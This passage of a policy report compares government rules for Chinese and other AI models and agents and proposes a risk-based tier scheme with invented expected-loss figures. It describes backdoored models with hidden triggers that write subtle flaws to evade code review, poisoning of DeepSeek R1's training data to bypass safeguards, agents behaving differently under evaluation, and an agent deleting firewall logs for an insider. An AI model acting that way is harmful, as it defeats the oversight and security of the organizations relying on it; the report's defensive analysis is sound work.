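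M-25-22 covers AI that an agency acquires, so it has little application to a model downloaded for free. M-25-21 also covers AI that an agency develops or uses, and would apply if the agency's own engineers built something on Kimi's weights. Under either memorandum, an agency is likely to learn little about the AI its contractors use on their own initiative. M-25-22 excludes such incidental use, though it tells agencies to consider whether a contract should require suppliers to disclose it.

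The government collects some of the information that a tiered rule would need. Civilian agencies must list their AI uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires them to report each high-impact use separately, but only to certify that they use certain common commercial products. This keeps the list manageable, but it also means that an agency could overlook a Chinese model inside an ordinary office program.

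The Federation of American Scientists (2026) found that agencies and suppliers struggled to follow AI guidance on top of the ordinary purchasing rules, especially when deciding at what stage to assess risk. That finding predates the current memoranda. M-25-22 at least specifies the timing, with a first judgement before the agency approaches the market and another before it chooses a supplier.

### Singapore's risk factors for agents

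Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its guidance specifically for AI agents. It published the first version on 22 January 2026 as a guide to best practice, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. IMDA revised the guidance in May after hearing from more than 60 companies.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of things that its tools and permissions let it do. This is close to the distinction between autonomy and access. An organization considering an agent should ask how likely the agent is to go wrong and how much harm would follow. IMDA gives examples for each factor:

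| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Public information | Customers' personal data |
| Permissions | Can read a database | Can also change it |
| Reversibility | Schedules meetings | Sends emails to outsiders |
| Autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step itself |
| Exposure | Reads files that trusted staff maintain | Reads the open web |
| Provider | The organization built the agent | An outside supplier reveals little about it |

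The framework leaves each organization to decide whether the risk that remains after its precautions is acceptable, so two ministries could judge the same agent differently.

A case study from the software company Dayos shows how the factors can become tiers. Dayos uses an agent to handle its staff's IT requests. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check the work. About 60% of requests, including password resets, went into the lowest tier, where the agent acts without an engineer and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent finds the cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes changes to live systems, security settings and permissions.

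Some tasks do not fit neatly into these tiers. Dayos treats a password reset as fully reversible, but if an intruder tricks the agent into resetting an employee's password, a second reset will not retrieve any documents the intruder has already copied. Dayos also puts "access requests" in the lowest tier and "permission modifications" in the highest, although giving somebody access usually means changing a permission. Dayos must have a finer rule that the case study leaves out.

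The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels. The lowest levels get a quick review. Before it enables the highest, MSD is building software to enforce its policies while the agents run. By default, it also confines outside suppliers' agents to the suppliers' own products, so an agent that comes with a sales program cannot access the company's other systems. This is the closest IMDA comes to an origin restriction, because where an agent comes from affects what it may access. But MSD's rule applies to all outside suppliers, whether they are American or Chinese.

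### The allied agencies' limit on agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents written with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), is not legally binding, but its main limit is stricter than anything in Singapore's framework. Under it, organizations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

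The agencies are this cautious because they doubt anyone can test agents properly yet. They warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, and that gaps in current methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Until methods improve, they want organizations to assume that agents may do unexpected things, and to put containment and the ability to undo mistakes ahead of efficiency. This reasoning applies to every developer's models.

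In one of their examples, an agent installs security updates and can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the evidence of what the insider has been doing. Nobody sabotaged or hacked the model, and an honest one might do the same. The company's mistake was giving an update installer permission to delete logs.

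The agencies recommend that a person approve each action where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. The people who design or run the system must decide when approval is necessary, so that the agent cannot decide for itself that an action is harmless.

It is not entirely clear how firm the low-risk limit is. The agencies acknowledge that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence, and much of their advice concerns powerful agents that a strict reading of the limit would rule out. They also leave organizations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so a determined manager could probably describe most tasks as low-risk. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) nevertheless repeated the limit in August, after an incident involving an agent, and extended the advice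 to individuals.

The agencies' only advice on origin is that outside components should come from "trusted sources", and they do not define trust or name a country. CISA helped write this guidance, which is based on use and not nationality, and it also rules on exceptions to the DeepSeek order, a ban based on origin alone.

### Controls still in preparation

NIST, the US standards institute, is preparing security controls for different kinds of AI use. It calls them overlays. In NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, an overlay is a fully specified set of controls that adapts NIST's general security catalogue to a particular situation. THE Journal's *Proposed NIST Cybersecurity Guidelines Aim to Safeguard AI Systems* (2025) lists the five planned categories:

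- generative AI, such as chatbots
- predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications
- single agents
- groups of agents that work together
- secure development practices for companies that build AI

NIST's categories therefore depend on what kind of system an organization has. An assistant that only writes text would get different controls from an agent, which would improve on rules that treat the two alike. But an agent that sorts a mailbox and one that runs a substation would both be single agents, so NIST would have to separate them in some other way, perhaps through the existing federal practice of grading computer systems by the harm a breach would cause. In August 2026 NIST was still calling the categories "proposed" and had published an annotated outline for predictive AI.

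Section 1533 of the defence act for 2026 also requires the Defence Department to set levels of assessment for AI models according to "ultimate use case-based risk". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that Congress did not define the phrase. The assessment framework is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. An agent that runs important servers might have a dozen users, so the department might not assess it, even though a graded rule should cover that sort of system.

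Section 1513 of the same act orders a security framework for AI that covers poisoned training data and deliberate tampering, as Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* explains. Congress asked for a use-based assessment and a defence against sabotage in the same law that bans DeepSeek outright under Section 1532. It did not connect these provisions, so a DeepSeek model whose use poses little risk does not get a waiver on that basis.

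### Australia's two directions

In July 2024, Australia's Department of Home Affairs directed government bodies to identify and manage the risk of foreign ownership, control or influence in the technology they buy and maintain. The direction requires them to assess a supplier's origin but leaves room for different answers for different uses. A department might accept a foreign-controlled supplier's software on a training computer and reject it for a database of informants.

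The February 2025 direction on DeepSeek allows no such flexibility. It required government bodies to remove the company's products, apps and web services from their systems and devices and keep them off. "Products" presumably includes downloaded weights, so the archive would also have to remove its offline summarizer.

The second direction came about two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, when staff were trying the new app. If Home Affairs had relied on the 2024 direction alone, each department would have had to do its own assessment, and some would have taken months. A single order was faster, and it suited an app that sends data to China. The reason for keeping the order equally broad after the rush is less clear, because departments could by then have assessed offline copies under the earlier direction.

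### How the documents compare

| Document | Date | Binding? | Origin | Autonomy | Data sensitivity | System permissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-25-21 (US) | April 2025 | Yes, for federal agencies | Prefers American AI | Not part of the test | Partly | Not directly |
| M-25-22 (US) | April 2025 | Yes, for federal agencies' purchases | Prefers American AI | Not part of the test | Partly | Not directly |
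| Singapore's framework | January 2026, revised May and June | No | No, but asks about outside suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allied agencies' guidance | May 2026 | No | "Trusted sources" only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planned US control overlays | Concept paper August 2025 | Unfinished | Not in the categories | Partly, through separate categories for agents | Not in the categories | Not in the categories |
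| Section 1533 (US) | Framework due June 2027 | Yes, for the Defence Department | Left to Section 1532 | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| Australia's direction on foreign control | July 2024 | Yes, for government bodies | Yes | Left to each body | Left to each body | Left to each body |
| Australia's direction on DeepSeek | February 2025 | Yes, for government bodies | Yes | No | No | No |

No row has a clear yes in all of the last four columns. The two documents with the best questions about use are both voluntary, and neither includes a question about which country a model comes from. The European Union's AI Act, which is a law, also sorts systems largely by purpose and applies to suppliers from any country.

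Some older or narrower rules come closer to combining several factors. The Czech warning considers a model's origin and one fact about its access, whether it can contact DeepSeek's servers. Britain's 2020 advice on Huawei went further by combining the supplier's risk with the equipment's function and, for some systems, the amount of personal data they held. But it covered phone networks, where autonomy was hardly an issue.

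An Australian department could draw all four questions from documents it already has. The 2024 direction requires it to ask who controls the supplier, and the allied guidance makes it ask what the agent may do. It would still have to decide for itself how concerns about who controls the supplier should affect what the agent may do. It might require more approvals for a Chinese model, give it fewer permissions, or refuse it altogether.

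### One purchase: an agent for a ministry's servers

Suppose a ministry wants an agent to manage its live servers. Its engineers plan to build the agent on Kimi K3.1 Pro and run the weights on the ministry's own computers. The ministry decides to follow the two most detailed documents, Singapore's framework and the allied agencies' guidance.

Under IMDA's factors, the plan looks dangerous. The agent would handle passwords and internal records, change live systems and read logs that may contain text from outsiders. Some of its mistakes would be permanent. The ministry can lower the risk by making the agent follow a fixed procedure and removing tools it does not need. IMDA advises blocking a forbidden tool in software instead of just telling the agent not to use it. The ministry would then have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

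The allied guidance gives a faster answer. Managing a ministry's live servers is neither low-risk nor non-sensitive, so the ministry should not use an agent for the whole job. It can still look for smaller tasks that qualify. A reasonable reading of the two documents leads to something like this:

| Task | Singapore's framework | Allied agencies' guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read logs without secrets and suggest repairs | Suitable | Probably low-risk |
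| Restart a test server | Suitable, with later checks | Probably low-risk |
| Install an update on a live server | A person approves first, or the agent stays out, as at Dayos | Outside the low-risk limit |
| Delete old logs | A person approves first | A person reviews the request before anything happens |
| Change administrators' permissions | A person approves first, or the agent stays out, as at Dayos | Outside the low-risk limit, and an agent may never change its own permissions |

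If the ministry went ahead with the third task anyway, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would want the agent to have its own identity, passwords that expire when the job is done, and no ability to write to the logs that record its actions. They would also want the ministry to start with a small trial, keep a way to restore the previous state, and pay somebody to test the agent's security by attacking it.

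Approval would probably become the weak point, because an engineer who has approved 300 good updates may approve the next one without reading it. IMDA calls this automation bias and suggests that organizations measure how often people overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. A two-second approval of a 40-line change, for example, would show that the engineer had not read it.

If the ministry replaced Kimi with an American model, almost nothing in the table would change. Under the allied guidance, the ministry would have to check whether Moonshot is a trusted source, but the guidance doesn't explain how. Singapore's framework might even favour the Chinese model. IMDA considers an agent safer if the organization built it and can see how it works, and the ministry's engineers built this one. They can inspect its tools, permissions and connecting code, though they don't know how Moonshot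 trained the model. An American company's hosted agent would do worse on that factor because the ministry could inspect much less of it.

A ministry that fears sabotage therefore has to add a question about the model's origin to either document. The answer would matter little for the first two tasks, because the agent can only suggest repairs or restart a machine that nobody depends on. For updates to live servers, the answer could determine whether the ministry buys the agent.

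## Where a proportionate line could fall

The ministry that wants Kimi to manage its servers still has to decide how much Moonshot's nationality should matter. Existing rules don't settle this, but the ministry can make a rough estimate of expected losses that accounts for both the model's origin and its permissions. That estimate supports barring Chinese models from a few dangerous jobs and allowing them, under conditions, in most others.

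### Company, function, network contact or permissions

Each rule depends on a fact that somebody has to check:

| Fact | Rules that use it | How easy it is to check | What the rules can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | US bans on DeepSeek and Kaspersky, Britain's Huawei ban of July 2020 | Easy, except for derived models and hidden components | Dangerous uses of other companies' products |
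| Function | Britain's Huawei rule of January 2020, the connected car rule | Easy for equipment, harder for software | A later change of function |
| Network contact | The Czech warning about DeepSeek | Easy | Harm that needs no outside contact |
| Permissions | The allied agencies' guidance on agents, Singapore's framework | Harder, because settings change | A trigger planted by the maker |

Several of these rules combine a supplier's origin with a second fact, such as function or network contact, but none combines origin with permissions. This gap is serious for agents because an agent's permissions determine most of the damage it can do, and a customer can change them in minutes.

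China also wants to distinguish between uses when it restricts AI exports. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) describes a draft list that two Chinese ministries published in October. The list would ban exports of AI agents designed for highly sensitive settings such as national defence and critical information infrastructure. Models with 2 trillion parameters or more, such as Kimi K3, could also face restrictions. The list could keep some Chinese products out of the most sensitive foreign systems, although Beijing isn't trying to protect foreign ministries.

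### Expected loss

Suppose that the ministry estimates four numbers for each job it might give a model:

- p, the chance that the model contains sabotage
- q, the chance that a sabotaged model meets its trigger in this job within a year
- d, the chance that a person or a safeguard catches the harm in time
- L, the loss that the model's permissions allow if nothing catches it

The expected yearly loss from sabotage is then p × q × (1 − d) × L. The figures below are invented. The same Chinese model does all three jobs, so p is 0.01 throughout:

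| Job | q | d | L | Expected yearly loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline summarizer | 0.1 | 0.5 | $100,000 | $50 |
| Reviewed coding assistant | 0.3 | 0.7 | $5 million | $4,500 |
| Server agent | 0.5 | 0.2 | $100 million | $400,000 |

For the server agent, these numbers mean a 1 in 250 chance each year of losing $100 million.

If a substitute from a trusted developer contains no sabotage and costs $20,000 more per year for each job, replacing the Chinese model is worth the cost only for the server agent. For the summarizer, the ministry would spend $20,000 to avoid an expected loss of $50.

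Banning all three uses is still far better than no restriction. It costs $60,000 and avoids $404,550, a net gain of $344,550 a year. The tiered rule, which bans only the server agent, gains $380,000, or $35,450 more. If sorting and checking the uses costs more than that difference, the full ban is better.

In the formula, a model's origin affects p, and its use affects the other three numbers. Since p is the same in every row, the 8,000-fold difference between the summarizer and the server agent comes entirely from how the ministry uses the model, and changing suppliers is unlikely to reduce p by that much.

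The substitute's p will be above zero. If p were 0.002 for an American model, the server agent's expected loss would still be $80,000 a year, so the ministry should limit that agent's permissions too.

Tighter permissions might replace the ban. Suppose the Chinese agent could reach only one small group of servers, which reduces L to $5 million, and an engineer had to approve each change, which raises d to 0.7. The expected loss would fall to $7,500, less than the price of the substitute. If the engineer approved everything without reading it, so that d stayed at 0.2, the loss would be $20,000 and the substitute would cost as much as it saved.

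The formula covers only sabotage, and leaves out losses from hijacking, honest mistakes and leaks to a developer's servers. The formula also treats a 1 in 250 chance of losing $100 million as equal to a certain loss of $400,000. A government that could not tolerate the larger loss might reasonably pay more than $400,000 to avoid it, as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim.

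### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

Nobody has a good estimate of p. Remler gives reasons to think it is higher for Chinese models. He argues in *Red Lines* that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political room to refuse a request from the party, and that Chinese rules give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. But Sharma (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that no state has been publicly confirmed to have used a Huawei backdoor for espionage, although Huawei equipment has been in foreign networks for many years.

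Outsiders can tamper with models too. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report in *AI Integrity* that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. Because DeepSeek was the victim, the case is a reason to raise p for any model trained on public code, including American ones.

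The ministry can still make some decisions without knowing p. Here are the same three jobs with p ten times lower and ten times higher:

| Job | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline summarizer | $5 | $50 | $500 |
| Reviewed coding assistant | $450 | $4,500 | $45,000 |
| Server agent | $40,000 | $400,000 | $4 million |

At all three values, the $20,000 substitute is worth buying for the server agent but not for the summarizer. Replacing the server agent is worthwhile once p exceeds 1 in 2,000, while the summarizer's expected loss would be only $5,000 even if the ministry were certain that the model contained sabotage. Only the coding assistant is a close decision, with a threshold of about 4.4%, so better evidence about a developer would be most useful there.

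The other numbers are also guesses, and q is the most doubtful because a saboteur chooses the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a backdoor that activates only when both signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company are present. The developer's tests would probably never contain both, but the intended victim would supply them every day. A saboteur might also choose harm that the victim's safeguards miss.

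The worst case is therefore a q of 1 and a d of 0. With p back at 0.01, the expected losses become $1,000 for the summarizer, $50,000 for the coding assistant and $1 million for the server agent. Banning the coding assistant would now cost less than the expected losses it would prevent. The case for allowing it depends on good code review, whereas allowing the summarizer would cost little even if every safeguard failed.

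Of the four numbers, the ministry has the most control over L, because the ministry decides what the model can reach. Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring models in use and blocking harmful actions, arguing that we may never be certain of a model's integrity. Doing this would raise d even if p is unknown.

### Four tiers

A government could in principle sort uses by how likely sabotage would have to be before a ban pays. Officials can't run that calculation for every office, so a workable scheme needs questions they can answer by looking. Can the model change anything? Does a person check its work before it takes effect? Can somebody undo a mistake? What secrets can it read? The answers suggest four tiers:

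| Tier | Typical uses | Conditions for every model | Extra conditions for models from a rival state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Text for a reader | Summarizing published reports, sorting customer comments | Safe file format, no tools, no outgoing connections, originals available | Tests for omissions if the subject is political |
| 2. Reviewed work | Writing code, suggesting repairs, screening files alongside an independent scanner | Review and testing before use, a sandbox for code, a record of which model did the work | A second review before code enters a tier 4 system |
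| 3. Limited action | Updating customer records, paying small refunds | A hijacking test, caps enforced outside the model, a way to reverse each action | A person approves each action |
| 4. Critical control | Running live government servers or water pumps, reading secrets, acting as the only security check | Minimal permissions, approval of serious actions, a tested way to recover | Not allowed |

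All four tiers assume that the operator hosts the model itself or uses a trusted host. A Chinese developer's own hosted service would remain off limits for unpublished government material, because the developer would receive the data.

If a use fits several tiers, the strictest one should apply. An agent that mostly summarizes email but can also reset passwords belongs in tier 4, even if it rarely resets one. According to China Briefing, a draft Chinese standard grades AI applications on five levels by the probability and severity of harm, and it also assigns each application the strictest level that applies.

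Tier 3 is the hardest to justify with numbers. Suppose an agent updates customer records, with a q of 0.4, a d of 0.5 and an L of $10 million (again invented). At a p of 0.01, its expected loss is $20,000, exactly the price of the substitute. A government that prefers three tiers could merge tier 3 with tier 4. It would lose some harmless uses, such as refunds capped at $20, but would no longer have to argue about which caps are low enough.

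Derived models such as Composer 2 should stay in the same tier as their base, because retraining may not remove a trigger. Researchers and official testers would need a standing exemption from the tier 4 ban for work on isolated machines.

The government could make these tiers binding on its own agencies and their contractors. Sharma observes that every restriction Congress has enacted on these models works through the government's own purchasing, and that a ban on downloads may not be lawful. Regulators would probably need new rules to apply the tiers to privately owned critical infrastructure, while Airbnb could treat them as advice. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, supports a similar separation, in which the government refuses to buy certain models but private companies may run them.

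### Other published proposals

*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, recommends something close to a tier scheme. It would block Chinese models by default in government and critical infrastructure. In other high-risk settings, companies would default to American or allied models. Elsewhere, they could use a Chinese model for sensitive code only with independent testing, contractual controls and continuous monitoring.

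These steps depend on the sector rather than the model's permissions, so Booz Allen would ban the ministry's offline summarizer along with its server agent. The list of high-risk settings also includes "production software development", which covers most of what professional programmers do.

Booz Allen's own tests give limited support for sorting models by country. In more than 2,800 trials with four Chinese models and one American one, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130% when the prompt described the user as part of the US government. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 showed no such effect. Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws deliberately. It also has a commercial interest in more testing.

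Other proposals differ in whether they consider origin at all:

- **The Little Tech Association**, writing for 179 founders and companies, accepts stricter requirements in government and critical infrastructure for models that an adversary's companies develop, control or operate remotely. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that it would exempt downloaded weights on domestic servers unless foreign control, remote access or data exposure continues. This resembles the Czech exemption and has the same gap, since a planted trigger needs no continuing control.
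- **Rosenquist, in *To Ban or Not Ban Chinese Open-Weight AI Models***, thinks limits or required controls might be plausible for core government departments, the defence industry and specific critical infrastructure. He also sorts by sector.
- **Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026)** would ignore origin. Every capable model would have to pass the same tests for cyber attacks, biological weapons and escape from human control before it could enter the American market. These tests measure dangerous abilities and would reveal little about a planted trigger. A pass would also admit a model to every use, from the archive to the servers.

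Remler's proposal in Just Security could include all of these factors, but he doesn't define the uses to restrict. The four tiers could supply that definition. *Red Lines* adds that the Commerce Department should publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release. The assessment would be especially useful for tier 3 if it covered hijacking.

Liability is an alternative to tiers. In 2025 the Trump administration considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Liability would give hosts a reason to estimate p and L themselves, but no host can honestly guarantee that a model contains no trigger.

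*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers for how openly a developer should release a model, depending on its demonstrated safety. Those tiers could help before the next release, but they can't help a ministry decide what to do with weights that anyone can already download.

### Summarizers that gain tools

A use classified as tier 1 could later move out of that tier, for example if somebody connected the archive's summarizer to the supplier approval program without telling the official who classified it. To enforce a tiered rule, an inspector therefore has to compare the machine's current connections with its approved ones, whereas under a complete ban, finding the model on the machine would be enough to show a violation.

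The best protection against an unreported change in use is to make the change impossible without help. If the archive's machine holds no passwords and has no network account, a clerk who wants to connect it must ask the IT department for both. That request can trigger a new classification. The scheme can also treat any unregistered use, or any registration more than a year old, as tier 4, so a department that forgets to report a change loses its permission to use a Chinese model.

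A clerk could still copy summaries into the approval program by hand. The scheme has no good technical way to prevent this, though a clerk could do the same with a summary from any model.

### Startup code in defence systems

Remler warns that code written for a startup may later end up with a defence contractor. Booz Allen thinks such code will be untraceable by then. If so, a startup's seemingly harmless use of a Chinese coding assistant could put a flaw in a weapon, and no rule about the startup's permissions would prevent it.

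How strictly code is reviewed should depend on where it will be used. A contractor already imports open-source code from strangers around the world, some of whom use Chinese models in countries where an American ban would not apply. It therefore has to check that code regardless of who or what wrote it. Semafor describes an option to designate Chinese models as a supply-chain risk, which would limit their use by companies that do business with the government. Only an economy-wide ban could cover a startup without government customers, and it still would not cover the foreign programmers.

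However, reviewers can miss sabotage. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the sabotaged model writes subtle flaws, such as timing errors and rare gaps in login checks, no more often than is normal for AI-written code. If reviewers caught only 20% of such flaws and the loss could reach $100 million, the expected loss from the coding assistant would rise from $4,500 to $240,000. For software that controls weapons, a contractor would have good reason to reject any code it knows came from a Chinese model. Tier 2 requires a record of the model for this purpose, but the record helps only if the startup kept one and passed it on.

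### Many copies of one model

Tiers are set for each use separately, but a single trigger could affect thousands of uses at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a coding assistant with the invented figures above. Their combined expected loss is $4.5 million a year. If every company used a different model, with independent risks, usually no more than two companies would lose $5 million each. If they all used the same model, there would be a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of losing about $450 million together. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but losing $450 million at once could be a national emergency.

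Widespread use also creates the dependence that the House chairmen fear. According to Sharma, the $5 billion programme to remove Chinese equipment from American phone networks began with only $1.9 billion. She thinks dependence on Chinese models is still shallow, because a ministry could switch to an American one within months. She expects switching to become harder as engineers build more tools around Chinese models and users come to rely on the next release.

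A ban would reduce this danger only if the replacements were varied. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a joint statement from July 2026 in which Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) recounts such a failure on 12 June, when Anthropic suspended two of its models for all customers after a US government directive. An office relying on either model would have had to find another that day.

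The tiers need another limit to deal with this. Britain capped Huawei's share of 5G base stations at 35% for a similar reason. A government could require its departments to use at least two unrelated base models for tier 2 and tier 3 work, and to test switching between them once a year. This would cost money, and derived models would make it harder to tell which products are unrelated.

### The cost of checking

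A tiered rule requires someone to classify every use, and a department with 500 small uses could spend more on forms than it saves on models. Supporters of tiers can reply that much of this work is necessary anyway, because an agent built on an American model also needs minimal permissions and a tested way to recover if it is in tier 4. The extra cost comes mainly from the lower tiers, where a short form and occasional spot checks might be enough.

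Bans based on a model's origin also require checks. *Marginal utility, matrix factorization, and the Key-Value (KV) cache* (2026) describes a project that decided to accept only models whose components all came from Europe or Canada. The project then had to reject Idefics2-8B because its image-processing component came from elsewhere. A government that wanted a complete ban on Chinese models would have to trace components in the same way.

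Bans can also lead employees to use AI tools in secret. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Suspicion is weak evidence, and employees who ignore a ban may also ignore the conditions of a tier. But an employee who is allowed to summarize a report with one AI tool has less reason to secretly use a prohibited one.

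Whether a tiered rule is better than a complete ban often depends on the price of the substitute. In the invented example, the tiered rule came out ahead by $35,450 a year when the substitute cost $20,000 more per job. If the substitute cost only $1,000 more, replacing the coding assistant would also be worth the cost, and the best tiered rule would beat a complete ban by $950. A single inspection could cost more than that, so a ministry with a cheap and equally good alternative should probably ban the Chinese model everywhere.
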